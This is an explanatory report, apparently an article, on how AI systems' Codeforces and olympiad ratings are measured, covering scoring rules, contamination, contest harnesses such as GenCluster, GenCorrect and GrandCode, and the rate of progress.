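The last entry is a comparison with the 2026 ranking mentioned earlier, in which the tenth-placed user was rated 3376 and the leader, Benq, was rated 3792. By the rating formula, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would finish ahead of Benq in about 14% of contests.

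Ratings this high imply that a model can solve most of the hardest problems on the site. A contestant rated 3455 should solve about 89% of problems rated 3100 and 44% of those rated 3500, the maximum. But in OpenAI's test, o3 solved only 3 of the 22 problems rated above 3000.

A model's rating also depends on how much reasoning it is allowed to do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rating rose 287 points, from 2919 at its "high" setting, which allows 128,000 tokens of context, to 3206 at its "max" setting, which allows 384,000.

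DeepSeek's September paper lists the same model at 3348 and the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 3289, up from 3052. Both models also did better than in June on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so DeepSeek had probably updated them. It may also have changed the contests in its Codeforces test, but this is hard for outsiders to tell because the benchmark is internal.

### Four ways to score a model

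The table compares the methods behind three of these ratings with CodeElo's method. Quan and colleagues built the CodeElo benchmark at Alibaba. The details for Deep Think are from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026).

| | o3 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests | 12, Division 1 or combined | All rounds in the period | 14, Division 1 | 54, all except Division 1 |
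| Dates | December 2023 to August 2024 | April to October 2025 | May to November 2025 | May to November 2024 |
| Problems | 102 | 222, all rated above 1500 | 114 | 387 |
| Submissions per problem | Up to 10, ranked from 1,162 programs | 1 | Up to 10, picked at random from 32 programs | Up to 8 |
| Tests | Full Codeforces tests, run by OpenAI | Not stated | Written by experts for DeepSeek | Run by Codeforces itself |
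| Speed | Median score of human solvers | Not stated | Median score of human solvers | Model submits within the first minute |

OpenAI judged each of o3's ten submissions on the full hidden tests, while a human whose program passes the pretests but fails the full tests finds out too late to fix it. This gave o3 an advantage, though probably a small one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* notes that Division 1 pretests usually catch the same mistakes as the full tests. o3 also made only 24 failed submissions on the 73 problems it solved, eight of them on a single problem.

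DeepSeek also allowed ten submissions, but picked them at random. If one of the 32 programs is correct, it has a 31% chance of being picked; if four are correct, the chance that at least one is picked is 80%. *DeepSeek-V4* averages the rating over every possible choice and order of submissions. OpenAI instead ranked o3's programs, which added about 11 solved problems. DeepSeek's method is stricter in this respect, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 482-point lead over o3 may understate the real gap.

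One attempt by Deep Think may include a lot of search, so Google DeepMind's single-attempt limit may be less strict than it looks. At the 2025 ICPC finals, several copies of Gemini worked on each problem and shared what they had tried. Google DeepMind does not explain how it turned the 222 results into a rating, or whether speed affected the rating.

Leaving out the easier problems could also have raised Deep Think's rating. If a rating is based on problem difficulty, failing an easy problem counts heavily against a high rating, because strong contestants almost never do so. Models sometimes do. For example, problem 1943A has a difficulty of only 1300, but 116 of o3's 1,162 programs for it were correct. A person with o3's rating should fail a problem of that difficulty about once in 3,600 tries.

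### How much is speed worth?

On Codeforces, a problem is worth fewer points the later a contestant solves it. Suppose a problem starts at 2,000 points. The fastest contestant solves it after 15 minutes and gets 1,875 points, while the median solver takes an hour and gets 1,500. Under OpenAI's rule, a model that solves the problem on its first submission gets 1,500 points, however long it took.

OpenAI chose this rule to reduce a model's advantage from working on every problem at once. It calculated that using o3's real thinking time would have given a higher rating, assuming enough GPUs to run all its attempts in parallel. The same rule could inflate a slower system's rating.

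The rule matters most near the top of the standings. The best humans are much faster than the median solver, so a model that solves the same problems will still finish behind them. The rule also gives no score for a problem that no human solved, and models have begun to solve such problems in live finals.

CodeElo's assumption favours the model instead, because a model that submits everything in the first minute finishes ahead of nearly everyone who solved the same problems after the same number of failures. In the reconstruction of AlphaCode 2's results, the model's speed was worth more than 500 rating points in one contest.

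### A few places can move a rating by hundreds of points

A model near the top of the standings has very few people above it, so one more solved problem can change its rating greatly. The table shows the rating the formula assigns to different places in an imaginary contest against 1,000 people all rated 2200.

| Place | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 3400 |
| 3rd | 3279 |
| 5th | 3158 |
| 10th | 3017 |
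| 20th | 2885 |

A model's rating rises by about 120 points each time the number of people ahead of it halves. The 249-point gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Deep Think is therefore roughly the difference between finishing fifth and finishing second. The table has no row for first place because a win is consistent with any sufficiently high rating. This will become a bigger problem as models win more of the replayed contests.

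Averaging over more contests reduces the effect of luck. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rating varies between contests by the 300 to 500 points that Quan and colleagues found for most models, an average over 14 contests has a standard error of about 80 to 130 points. Stronger models may vary less, and some of the luck cancels out when two models take the same contests. Even so, the 38-point gap between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 is too small to show which is better.

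The choice of contests can matter even more. Quan and colleagues calculated these ratings for o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, in each type of round.

| Type of round | Number of rounds | o1-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions 1 and 2 combined | 8 | 1197 |
| Division 2 | 33 | 1541 |
| Division 3 | 10 | 1906 |
| Division 4 | 3 | 1792 |
| All | 54 | 1578 |

Testing o1-mini only in Division 3 rounds would have given it a rating 709 points higher than testing it only in combined rounds. Speed is probably part of the reason. Many people solve the same problems in an easy round, and a model that submits in the first minute ranks above all of them. OpenAI and DeepSeek used harder rounds for their published ratings, so those ratings are more comparable with each other than with CodeElo's.

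### Submitting to the real site

Companies that judge programs themselves may accept wrong ones, as DeepMind did with AlphaCode's early tests. Quan and colleagues avoided this by having a bot submit each program to Codeforces and read the result. Codeforces ran its hidden tests on its own machines and used its own checkers for problems with several right answers. A slow program that might have passed on a faster computer therefore failed, as it would have for a human contestant.

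Of the 33 models tested this way, o1-mini was rated higher than about 89% of users, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, was rated higher than about 64%. The other 31 were all rated 710 or below, which put them in roughly the bottom quarter of users.

The test also showed that the programming language affects the rating. When no language was specified, nearly all the models used Python more than 95% of the time. Quan and colleagues compared five models in both languages, and all five did better in C++, which runs faster. Human competitors seem to know this, since 201 of 250 randomly chosen human submissions were in C++.

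Tests that use the real site can still differ in how many attempts they allow and how they treat time. They also add load to a site that people are using, which is partly why Quan and colleagues stopped at eight attempts. They kept their submission software private until they could ask Codeforces for permission to release it. For o3, OpenAI instead ran the full Codeforces tests on its own computers and submitted solutions to the hardest problems by hand to confirm that the results matched.

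### What olympiad medallists found

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) examined the claim that models now outperform elite human programmers. The team collected 584 problems from Codeforces, ICPC and IOI contests, saving each one before any solutions appeared online. Olympiad medallists labelled the problems by the kind of thinking they require and studied the models' mistakes line by line. For the main results, each model had one attempt per problem and could not run its code.

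| Model | Easy (rated up to 2000) | Medium (above 2000, up to 3000) | Hard (above 3000) | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9% | 0% | 0% | 592 |

None of the 20 models solved a hard problem, which is about what their ratings predict. A person rated 2116 would solve a problem rated 3100 about once in 290 tries, and even a grandmaster rated 2400 would do so only about once in 57. The percentages for easy and medium problems are all multiples of 1/71, so they seem to come from 71 problems of each kind instead of the full collection.

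OpenAI's own figures for o3 show that the same model can look either very weak or impressive on hard problems. The table groups the 102 problems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* by the difficulty levels that Zheng and colleagues used.

| Difficulty | Problems | Solved with one random program | Solved with up to ten ranked submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 43 | 77% | 93% |
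| Medium | 37 | 33% | 81% |
| Hard | 22 | 1% | 14% |

With one attempt per problem, o3 would usually have solved none of the hard ones either.

The number of attempts also explains much of the gap between companies' ratings and independent ones. DeepSeek rated R1 at 2029, 587 points above its rating in *LiveCodeBench Pro*. OpenAI reported 2719 for o4-mini, 603 points above the independent figure. When Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini ten attempts per problem instead of one, at its medium reasoning setting, its rating rose from 1793 to 2334. They suspected that most of the remaining gap of nearly 400 points came from OpenAI letting the model run code. Part of it may also have come from the reasoning setting, since they could afford only three attempts per problem at the high setting, where each pass through the problems cost about $200.

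### Which problems did models find hard?

The medallists' labels show that the models of early 2025 did well on problems that require known techniques or long but systematic derivations, and badly on "observation-heavy" problems, where the solution is short once the contestant notices the right fact. Most of the models examined had ratings below 1500 on game theory, greedy methods and similar topics.

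In one game played on red and blue cells, Alice and Bob take turns painting over two neighbouring cells. Alice's pair must include a red cell and Bob's a blue one, and the first player who cannot move loses. The player whose colour has more cells always wins. If the numbers are equal, the winner depends only on the lengths of the stretches in which red and blue alternate, and the values needed to find the winner eventually repeat every 34 cells. A contestant who sees this can write the program in about 20 lines, but no standard technique leads directly to these observations.

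Reasoning helped less with such problems. DeepSeek-R1's rating on combinatorics problems was nearly 1,400 points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning, but its improvement in game theory was among the smallest of any topic. Extra attempts helped more, perhaps because a model can guess a pattern and sometimes be right.

The medallists compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. o3-mini made 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm but 25 fewer in turning the idea into code. It also failed the example tests 45 more times than the people did. This difference is less revealing because the people could run their programs before submitting and o3-mini could not.

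Models also struggled with interactive problems, in which a program queries the judge and uses the answers to find a hidden value. o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1500 on these problems. OpenAI had left one contest out of o3's test because it contained an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. Interactive problems make up only 4% of the *LiveCodeBench Pro* collection, so the omission probably made little difference to o3's rating.

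Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models' high ratings came mostly from precise coding and tools, not superior reasoning. This was a reasonable reading of their results, but it soon stopped describing the best systems. Three months later, Gemini solved the ICPC finals' Problem C, which also depended on noticing the right fact.

Later models have also scored much higher on the benchmark itself. LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench Pro* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887, 771 points above the best model of June 2025. DeepSeek's paper lists the same model at 3052. The 165-point difference between the two figures is smaller than the differences for R1 and o4-mini.

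### How can a model that wins gold rank below the top tenth?

*LiveOIBench*, another independent benchmark from 2025, tested 34 models on problems from recent informatics olympiads. The best, GPT-5, reached the 81.76th percentile of human contestants. At the IOI, where about the top twelfth of contestants win gold, that percentile would earn silver. Yet OpenAI reported gold-medal results that year at the IOI and at the ICPC finals, where GPT-5 wrote 11 of the 12 accepted solutions.

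Benchmark results and live contest results measure different things. A benchmark usually tests one public model with a modest amount of computation. OpenAI's live entries combined several models and selected which of their programs to submit.

More computation also helps when the model stays the same. NVIDIA's larger run, for example, raised gpt-oss-120b from bronze to gold on the 2025 IOI problems. Even a few extra attempts can help. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared models with the medal thresholds of past IOIs and ICPC finals. With the best of five submissions counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached bronze at five IOIs and silver at another, although a single attempt at these problems usually failed. Because the contests were old, the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

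The single-attempt figures are the better guide to what a model will do when asked once, while the live results are better evidence of what a company can achieve when it spends heavily on one contest.

### Were the problems in the training data?

A simple test for contamination is to compare a model's results on problems from before and after the end of its training data. In March 2023, Horace He, who later reconstructed AlphaCode 2's rating, tried this on GPT-4 with very easy Codeforces problems. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but a difference this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the two sets were equally difficult.

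Contamination on this scale would make a rating from old contests meaningless. OpenAI therefore tested o3 only on rounds held after its training data ended and searched that data for similar problems as a further check.

In the published results, o3 solved 39 of 54 problems (72%) in the first six test contests and 34 of 48 (71%) in the last six, although the later contests had more problems rated above 3000. If newer material had leaked into o3's training data, it would probably have helped most on the earliest contests, because their solutions had been online the longest. The similar solve rates do not rule out a leak of one or two problems, but contamination is unlikely to explain much of o3's rating.

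The evidence for the newest ratings is weaker, because solutions to the problems had been online for months by the time the companies published. Google DeepMind used problems from April to October 2025 and published its results in February 2026. The contests DeepSeek used ended in November 2025, about seven months before its paper. Google DeepMind also doesn't say when Deep Think's training data ended, so readers cannot check whether it ended before the contests.

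A model with internet access can also find a solution during the test. Saving problems early, as Zheng and colleagues did, does not prevent this once the solutions are online, so researchers have to block web searches or test the model while the contest is still running.

### Cheating and the human side of the scale

All these ratings depend on the assumption that the people in the standings solved the problems themselves. Codeforces introduced its rule restricting AI in September 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1. Contestants may use AI to translate a problem statement or complete small pieces of code, but not to work out the solution or write the main part of the program.

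The rule is hard to enforce because most contestants work at home. Codeforces can look for nearly identical submissions, but a language model can write a different program each time. An unusually good result doesn't prove cheating either, because people improve.

Cheating can lower the ratings of honest contestants. Suppose a contestant expects to finish 100th in the imaginary field of 1,000 people described above. Fifty people who would normally finish behind her use AI and finish ahead, so she comes 150th. Under Codeforces' formula, she loses about 20 points without having played any worse.

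Cheating with AI would affect the ratings of AI systems too, but not always in the same direction. If honest people's ratings fall, beating them raises a model's rating less. The model also loses places to contestants who used AI. But if people reach high ratings by cheating and later compete without help, beating them raises a model's rating too much.

o3 was tested only on contests held before o1 came out, when public models were much too weak to help a strong contestant. Deep Think and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were compared with human results from 2025, when anyone could use o4-mini. Those contestants may have had more help from AI, which makes a direct comparison with o3's rating less certain.

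It is unclear whether cheating has shifted human ratings. The top rating fell from 4009 in November 2024 to 3792 in the 2026 ranking, which would fit with honest contestants losing points to cheaters, but the top rating depends on the form of one or two people and could have fallen for many other reasons. A better test would be to follow many contestants who also compete in supervised onsite contests, and check whether their Codeforces ratings fell while their onsite results stayed the same.

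## Did contest-specific methods disappear?

AlphaCode depended on methods that people had designed for programming contests, but by 2025 OpenAI was reporting top results without them. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* presents o3's olympiad score as evidence that large-scale reinforcement learning is enough on its own. After the ICPC finals that September, Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said, in a statement Willison quotes, that the company's entry had used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". A harness is the software around a model that decides how many answers to generate and which ones to submit.

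OpenAI makes one claim about training and another about the harness. They need separate tests because a general-purpose model can run inside an elaborate contest harness, and a model trained heavily on contest problems can just submit its first answer. Several teams have built contest systems since o3, and their results give some idea of how much training and the harness each contribute.

### A general model in a contest harness

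GenCluster is the selection procedure that took gpt-oss-120b to a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems. NVIDIA's researchers described it in October 2025 in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. They used the model as OpenAI had released it, so everything they added for the contest was in the harness:

1. The model writes up to 5,000 programs for each of the olympiad's 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in all.
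2. It also writes test inputs and validators, and the system groups programs with identical outputs, much as o1-ioi did.
3. The clusters then play a tournament. Each is represented by the program with the longest chain of thought. The model compares two of these programs at a time and picks the one it thinks is better. Each cluster plays about ten games, and the number of wins decides its rank.
4. The system submits programs from the highest-ranked clusters, starting with the last subtask of each problem, which is usually the hardest.

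GenCluster's score rose from 332.27 points with 50 samples per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. The researchers also tried other ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same large pool of programs.

| Rule for choosing submissions | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest cluster first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs are most common among all programs | 314.22 |
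| Tournament, with a random program representing each cluster | 406.49 |
| Tournament, with the longest chain of thought representing each cluster | 446.75 |

Starting with the largest cluster, which had worked best for AlphaCode, did no better than chance. On a hard olympiad subtask, correct programs are so rare that any common mistake produces a bigger cluster. The tournament can still find the small cluster of correct programs, because cluster size doesn't affect the comparisons.

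Choosing the program with the longest chain of thought did worse than random selection with gpt-oss-120b, though it helped when choosing between programs in the same cluster. This is also surprising, because OpenAI had used almost the same rule to choose o3's olympiad submissions. A simple selection rule may therefore work with one model but not another.

Selecting by tournament rather than at random added about 147 points, without which this model would have been far from gold. Its score of 446.75 comes from a single run and is only eight points above the gold threshold, so another run might have fallen short.

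### Training on 22,000 contest problems

In a September 2026 NVIDIA paper, Ficek and colleagues also tested the training, starting from two of the company's general-purpose models. Nemotron-3-Nano has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, so it takes little compute to run. Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion and uses 55 billion for each token. The contest versions are called Nano-CC and Ultra-CC.

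The team collected 22,000 problems from online sites and from 16 families of competitions held over the past two decades. Software agents gathered each problem's statement, limits, tests and known solutions. The team kept a problem only if its tests gave full marks to the correct solutions and failed the wrong ones. This check would have caught many of the faulty tests in CodeContests. The team also removed the problems it planned to use for evaluation.

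The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. AlphaCode had learned from human-written programs, with no record of how people had found the solutions. Nano-CC and Ultra-CC instead learned from chains of thought written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It produced 1.2 million chains for Nano and about 478,000 for Ultra, with more for harder problems. In some examples it improved an earlier solution, which prepared both models to revise their own work.

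The team then applied reinforcement learning, but only to Nano, because it would have taken too much compute for Ultra. At each step, Nano wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems, and a program earned a reward only if it got full marks. The team kept the version from step 39, by which point Nano had written about 40,000 programs.

### Five rounds of ten submissions

GenCluster used the judge's verdicts mainly to avoid wasting submissions on subtasks it had already solved. On the 2025 olympiad, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used them to improve its programs, as human contestants do after a failed submission. The system worked on each subtask for up to 50 rounds, writing 40 programs per round, and showed the model its earlier submissions with their verdicts. On one problem that called for a heuristic algorithm, it scored more than 86 points within five rounds.

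Ficek and colleagues built a simpler version called GenCorrect. In each of its five rounds, the model writes up to 200 programs per problem and submits ten, which uses all 50 submissions the IOI allows.

GenCorrect chooses ten programs that differ as much as possible. It starts with one that compiles and looks complete, then repeatedly adds the program least like any already in the set C:

c_next = argmax over c of ( min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)] )

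Here sim(c, z) measures the textual similarity of two programs from 0 to 1. Suppose C contains two programs. Candidate A has a similarity of 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other, while candidate B has a similarity of 0.5 to both. A's distance to the nearest program in C is 0.1 and B's is 0.5, so GenCorrect adds B. After choosing ten programs, it assigns each of the others to the nearest one and submits the most complete-looking program from each group. Unlike AlphaCode and GenCluster, it doesn't run the programs on generated inputs.

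In the next round, the model receives the best score so far on each subtask and several earlier programs, with instructions to pick one subtask that still has points left and focus on it, starting from scratch if the earlier programs don't help.

### Dividing the credit

The table shows the small model's score on the 2025 olympiad at each stage. The first three scores are averages for a single program per problem.

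| Stage | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 130 | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 280 | 150 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 11 |
| First round of GenCorrect, ten submissions | 361 | 70 |
| Five rounds of GenCorrect, 50 submissions | 468 | 108 |

GenCorrect accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement and fine-tuning for most of the rest, but these gains depend on each other. When the model wrote 200 programs and could submit all of them, it scored only 272 before fine-tuning and 461 after. More attempts would not have brought the original model close to gold, because it rarely wrote a good program for the harder subtasks.

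The 108 points gained in the later rounds are not all due to feedback either, since each round also adds 200 programs and ten submissions. Ficek and colleagues did not run five rounds without feedback for comparison. Still, the model scored 468 points with 50 submissions, slightly more than it scored with 200 unfiltered submissions.

Reinforcement learning added 11 points, which looks very small next to its role in o1 and o3, but the run was short and came after fine-tuning had already supplied most of the skill. When the team skipped fine-tuning, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score from about 130 to 149. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was a strong reasoning model that scored about 332 points from a single program per problem, and fine-tuning mostly transferred part of that ability to a much cheaper model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a company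 should train a model that has no stronger model to learn from.

Ultra-CC scored 344 points in the first round of GenCorrect, behind Nano-CC, but reached 502 by the fifth. The larger model apparently made better use of the judge's feedback. Both systems beat GenCluster's score with at most 6,000 programs in total, while GenCluster used 195,000. Part of this difference comes from the models, since Nano-CC and Ultra-CC also did better than gpt-oss-120b when each was limited to a single program.

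### The 2026 olympiad

For the live run in August 2026, the team made several changes to maximize its score from one attempt. One was to train Ultra-CC on chains of thought from a different teacher model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. This raised Ultra-CC's single-program score on the 2025 problems from 50.7% to 59.4% of the available points.

The team then gave up most of that gain for speed. It stored the model's parameters in a less precise number format, which lowered the score to 52.8% but let each GPU produce 3.7 times as many tokens per second. The extra speed mattered more than the lost points because the contest had a five-hour limit and the system had to write hundreds of programs for each problem. In the last round the system wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200 and chose among them by running them on generated inputs, as GenCluster had done.

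The run used up to 760 GPUs. If the answers averaged about 84,000 tokens, as they did on the 2025 problems, writing all 10,800 programs took roughly 0.9 billion tokens. GenCluster had used eight times as many tokens to write its programs, and the same number again to rank them.

The score of 535.4 beat the best human contestant by 37 points and the gold threshold of 361.12 by 174. The problems were not yet public, so the model could not have seen them in training. However, NVIDIA was not an official entrant and nobody from the olympiad supervised the run, so outsiders must rely on the team's statement that it followed the rules on time and human help.

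Afterwards, the team ran the ordinary five-round version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. It averaged 521.72, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8. The live result is well within that range, so the special final round may have added little or nothing. A typical run of the ordinary version would have won the olympiad, but the lowest-scoring run was just below the best human's 498.27.

### GrandCode on Codeforces

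The most specialised of the recent systems entered live Codeforces rounds in March 2026. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) describes this system, which comes from the company DeepReinforce and combines several models. The main model, which writes the solutions, is Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, trained further on contest problems.

A smaller model proposes facts about a problem that might make it easier. For "Binary Not Search and Queries", it might guess that the answer is the largest distance between the first and last appearance of any value. The system tests this guess on small random inputs against a slow program that tries every possibility. If the guess fails, the smaller model receives the counterexample and proposes a new guess. Only guesses that pass go to the main model. Another small model summarises very long chains of thought, and a third writes inputs designed to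 break the candidate programs.

o3 had learned to check its work against a slow program without instructions. GrandCode's designers built the same check into the system. They also tested the input generator on 50 Codeforces problems, asking whether a program that passed the system's own tests would pass the real ones. It did on 42 problems with the basic tests and on 48 with the more adversarial ones.

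Training such a system is slow, because a single attempt goes through several stages and each test of a program can take more than a minute. The usual method, GRPO, waits for the final result before it changes the model. GrandCode's version, Agentic GRPO, updates the model twice for each stage t:

- at once, using the stage's own reward r_t
- at the end, using the correction r_N − r_t, where r_N is the final reward

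The early reward and the later correction add up to r_N, the final program's reward. If an early stage looks successful and receives 1, but the final program fails and receives 0, the correction is −1 and cancels the early reward. In practice, they cancel only approximately because the method rescales them separately.

GrandCode also keeps learning during the contest. On a hard problem, it adjusts a small set of added parameters for that problem alone, using the scores of its own attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes the average score, but here one good program is enough. The system therefore ranks its attempts and gives the one in place j a weight proportional to e^(−λj). All attempts count equally when λ is 0, while the best of many attempts gets about 63% of the weight when λ is 1.

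The team measured the gains on 100 problems, 20 of them at the hardest level.

| System | Solved, out of 100 | Hardest level, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 64 | 4 |
| After fine-tuning and the addition of summaries | 72 | 7 |
| After reinforcement learning of all the models together | 81 | 13 |
| With learning during the test | 85 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, for comparison | 75 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4, for comparison | 72 | 7 |

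Reinforcement learning helped far more here than it had with Nano-CC, especially on the hardest problems. The gain from the last step is less certain, because the difficulty-weighted score rose by only 1.2 points. Solving two more of the hardest problems should have added at least 3.3 points, unless the system stopped solving some others.

### First place in three rounds

GrandCode finished first in all three Codeforces rounds it entered and was the first entrant to solve every problem.

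| Round | Division | Time allowed | All problems solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1087, 21 March | 2 | 2 h | 51 min |
| 1088, 28 March | 1 and 2 combined | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 41 min |
| 1089, 29 March | 2 | 2 h 15 min | 57 min |

Round 1088 is the best evidence because it was a combined round, in which Codeforces's strongest users compete for rating points, whereas Division 2 rounds are for weaker contestants. Finishing first there is still remarkable. Codeforces judged the programs itself, so there is little doubt that they were correct.

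The team used three ordinary-looking accounts. The entries appear to have broken the AI restriction MikeMirzayanov announced, which also covers unofficial participants. Li, Sun and colleagues write that Codeforces may remove accounts it suspects of using AI and looks especially closely at those near the top. So they waited until the human contestants had nearly finished before submitting the full set of solutions.

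This delay lowered GrandCode's official score. The paper also gives a higher score for each round, based on separate submissions made as soon as each solution was ready. In Round 1088, the official score was 15,008, which was still enough for first place, and the higher score was 16,511. But the organisers did not know an AI system was competing, so nobody could check how it worked or whether people helped it. The team doesn't report how much computation GrandCode used.

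### A general model with one attempt

NVIDIA's and DeepReinforce's systems show that contest-specific methods can still produce very high scores, but not that such methods are necessary. Ficek and colleagues tested several models without a harness, using a single program per problem. The IOI column gives the share of available points, and the other two columns give the share of problems solved.

| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC finals 2025 | *LiveCodeBench Pro* |
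|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.8% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| Ultra-CC, trained for contests | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| Nano-CC, trained for contests | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |

GLM-5.2 did better than both contest-trained models on all three tests. It also beat the version of Ultra-CC that had learned from it, scoring 66.0% on the IOI problems to that version's 59.4%. Its score comes to about 396 points, only 42 short of gold, with one program per problem and no selection. Yet Zhipu AI did not build it mainly for contests. According to The Decoder, the company focused its training on programming jobs that take hours and thousands of steps, such as large implementations and difficult debugging.

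Contamination may account for part of GLM-5.2's lead. NVIDIA removed the 2025 olympiad from its own training data but had no control over Zhipu AI's, and the problems had been online for months when GLM-5.2 came out. The 2026 problems would have been a fairer test, but Ficek and colleagues report no GLM-5.2 score on them.

### What does "general" mean?

A general-purpose model's training may still include many contest problems. Zhipu AI's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes the training of GLM-5.2's predecessor, which included a stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools, in roughly equal parts. The code part combined scientific programming tasks with contest problems, mainly from Codeforces and from collections such as TACO. The model received a reward only for correct answers.

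This is close to how NVIDIA trained Nano-CC. The main difference is that contest problems made up less than a quarter of this stage for GLM-5, and other kinds of training followed. The model card for *GLM-5.2-FP8* links to the same technical report, so GLM-5.2 was probably trained on contest problems in a similar way.

DeepSeek-R1 was trained on programming problems too, and they are an obvious choice for any company that needs thousands of hard tasks that can be marked automatically. Training on contest problems has therefore become standard for reasoning models.

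OpenAI has said that it trained no model specifically for the 2025 IOI or ICPC, which rules out a special version like o1-ioi. The general training data could still have included thousands of old IOI and ICPC problems, since OpenAI has not published a list of what its models trained on.

A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with contest problems and one without, and enter both in the same contest. No such comparison is available for any of the systems described here. The evidence supports the claim that a company no longer needs a separate model for each contest, but not the stronger claim that a model can reach this level without practising on contest problems.

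### Who still gains from specialised methods?

Separate contest training helps small models most. On *LiveCodeBench Pro*, fine-tuning raised Nano's solve rate from 17.6% to 70.7%, but Ultra's only from 72.6% to 74.5%. *DRIVE* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on carefully chosen contest problems raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on Codeforces problems by a relative 58%, to 18.2%. The best earlier model of that size had reached 13.2%. This training is worthwhile for a team that wants a cheap model or one it can run itself.

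A good harness can help stronger models too. *Solvita* (2026) tested three general models on 12 Codeforces rounds, with and without software that has them work through a problem in repeated steps. Their estimated ratings were between 2700 and 2850 without the software and at least 3000 with it. This is weaker evidence than a live result because the rounds took place long before the paper appeared, and more than 120 rounds before the ones GrandCode entered.

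How much a harness helps also depends on the contest's rules. At the IOI, where the judge scores each subtask separately, four extra rounds of GenCorrect added 108 points to Nano-CC's score. On the ICPC problems, where a program either passes or fails, the same four rounds raised the average number solved only from 8.6 to 9.4 out of 12. On Codeforces, making 50 attempts at a problem would also lower the score.

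OpenAI seems to have kept only the simplest parts of the harness. At both 2025 contests, a model helped choose which programs to submit, and at the 2026 AtCoder finals, a small program gave the model more test-time compute. Neither method depends on the details of a particular contest, unlike o1-ioi's separate subtask statements and tuned penalties.

It is still unclear whether the strongest general models would gain much from the remaining contest-specific methods. The most useful missing result is GLM-5.2's score with GenCorrect. If GLM-5.2 beat Ultra-CC with the same harness and computing time, anyone able to run this larger teacher model would not have needed NVIDIA's contest training.

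## How fast was the human range crossed?

AI took about four and a half years to go from the middle of the field to the top. AlphaCode finished close to the median in Codeforces contests from December 2021, and in July 2026 OpenAI's system beat every human finalist at AtCoder. General-purpose models started later but moved faster, rising from near the bottom of the Codeforces ratings to the top 0.2% of competitors in about seven months and beating the best humans 19 months after that.

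### Points per month

Codeforces ratings are the easiest way to measure the speed of progress, because a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one anywhere on the scale. The table dates each system by the month its company announced it. AlphaCode 2's rating is Chilli's unrounded reconstruction.

| Announced | System | Rating | Points gained | Months taken | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
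| February 2022 | AlphaCode | 1238 | – | – | – |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | 1630 | 392 | 22 | 18 |
| December 2024 | o3 | 2724 | 1,094 | 12 | 91 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 3455 | 731 | 14 | 52 |

A system gaining 18 points a month takes nearly two years to improve its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold. At 91 points a month, this takes about four and a half months, and at 52 points a month, nearly eight months.

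The speed-up in 2024 is too large to be a measurement error. Progress would have been equally fast before and after AlphaCode 2 only if that system's rating were about 2200, which is 570 points above Chilli's estimate. Google DeepMind placed AlphaCode 2 between Expert and Candidate Master, which means below 1900.

The slowdown after o3 is much less certain. If o3's rating is about 250 points too high relative to Deep Think's, the slowdown disappears and both rates are about 70 points a month. An error of that size is quite possible because o3 could run its own code and submit up to ten programs per problem, while Deep Think had one submission and, according to a post by the Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026), no tools. When Zheng and colleagues gave o4-mini ten attempts instead of one, its rating rose by 541 points.

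Announcement dates add to the uncertainty because a company may have a result for months before publishing it. Google tested Deep Think on contests up to October 2025, so it could have had the rating as early as November. In that case the last rate would be 66 points a month instead of 52.

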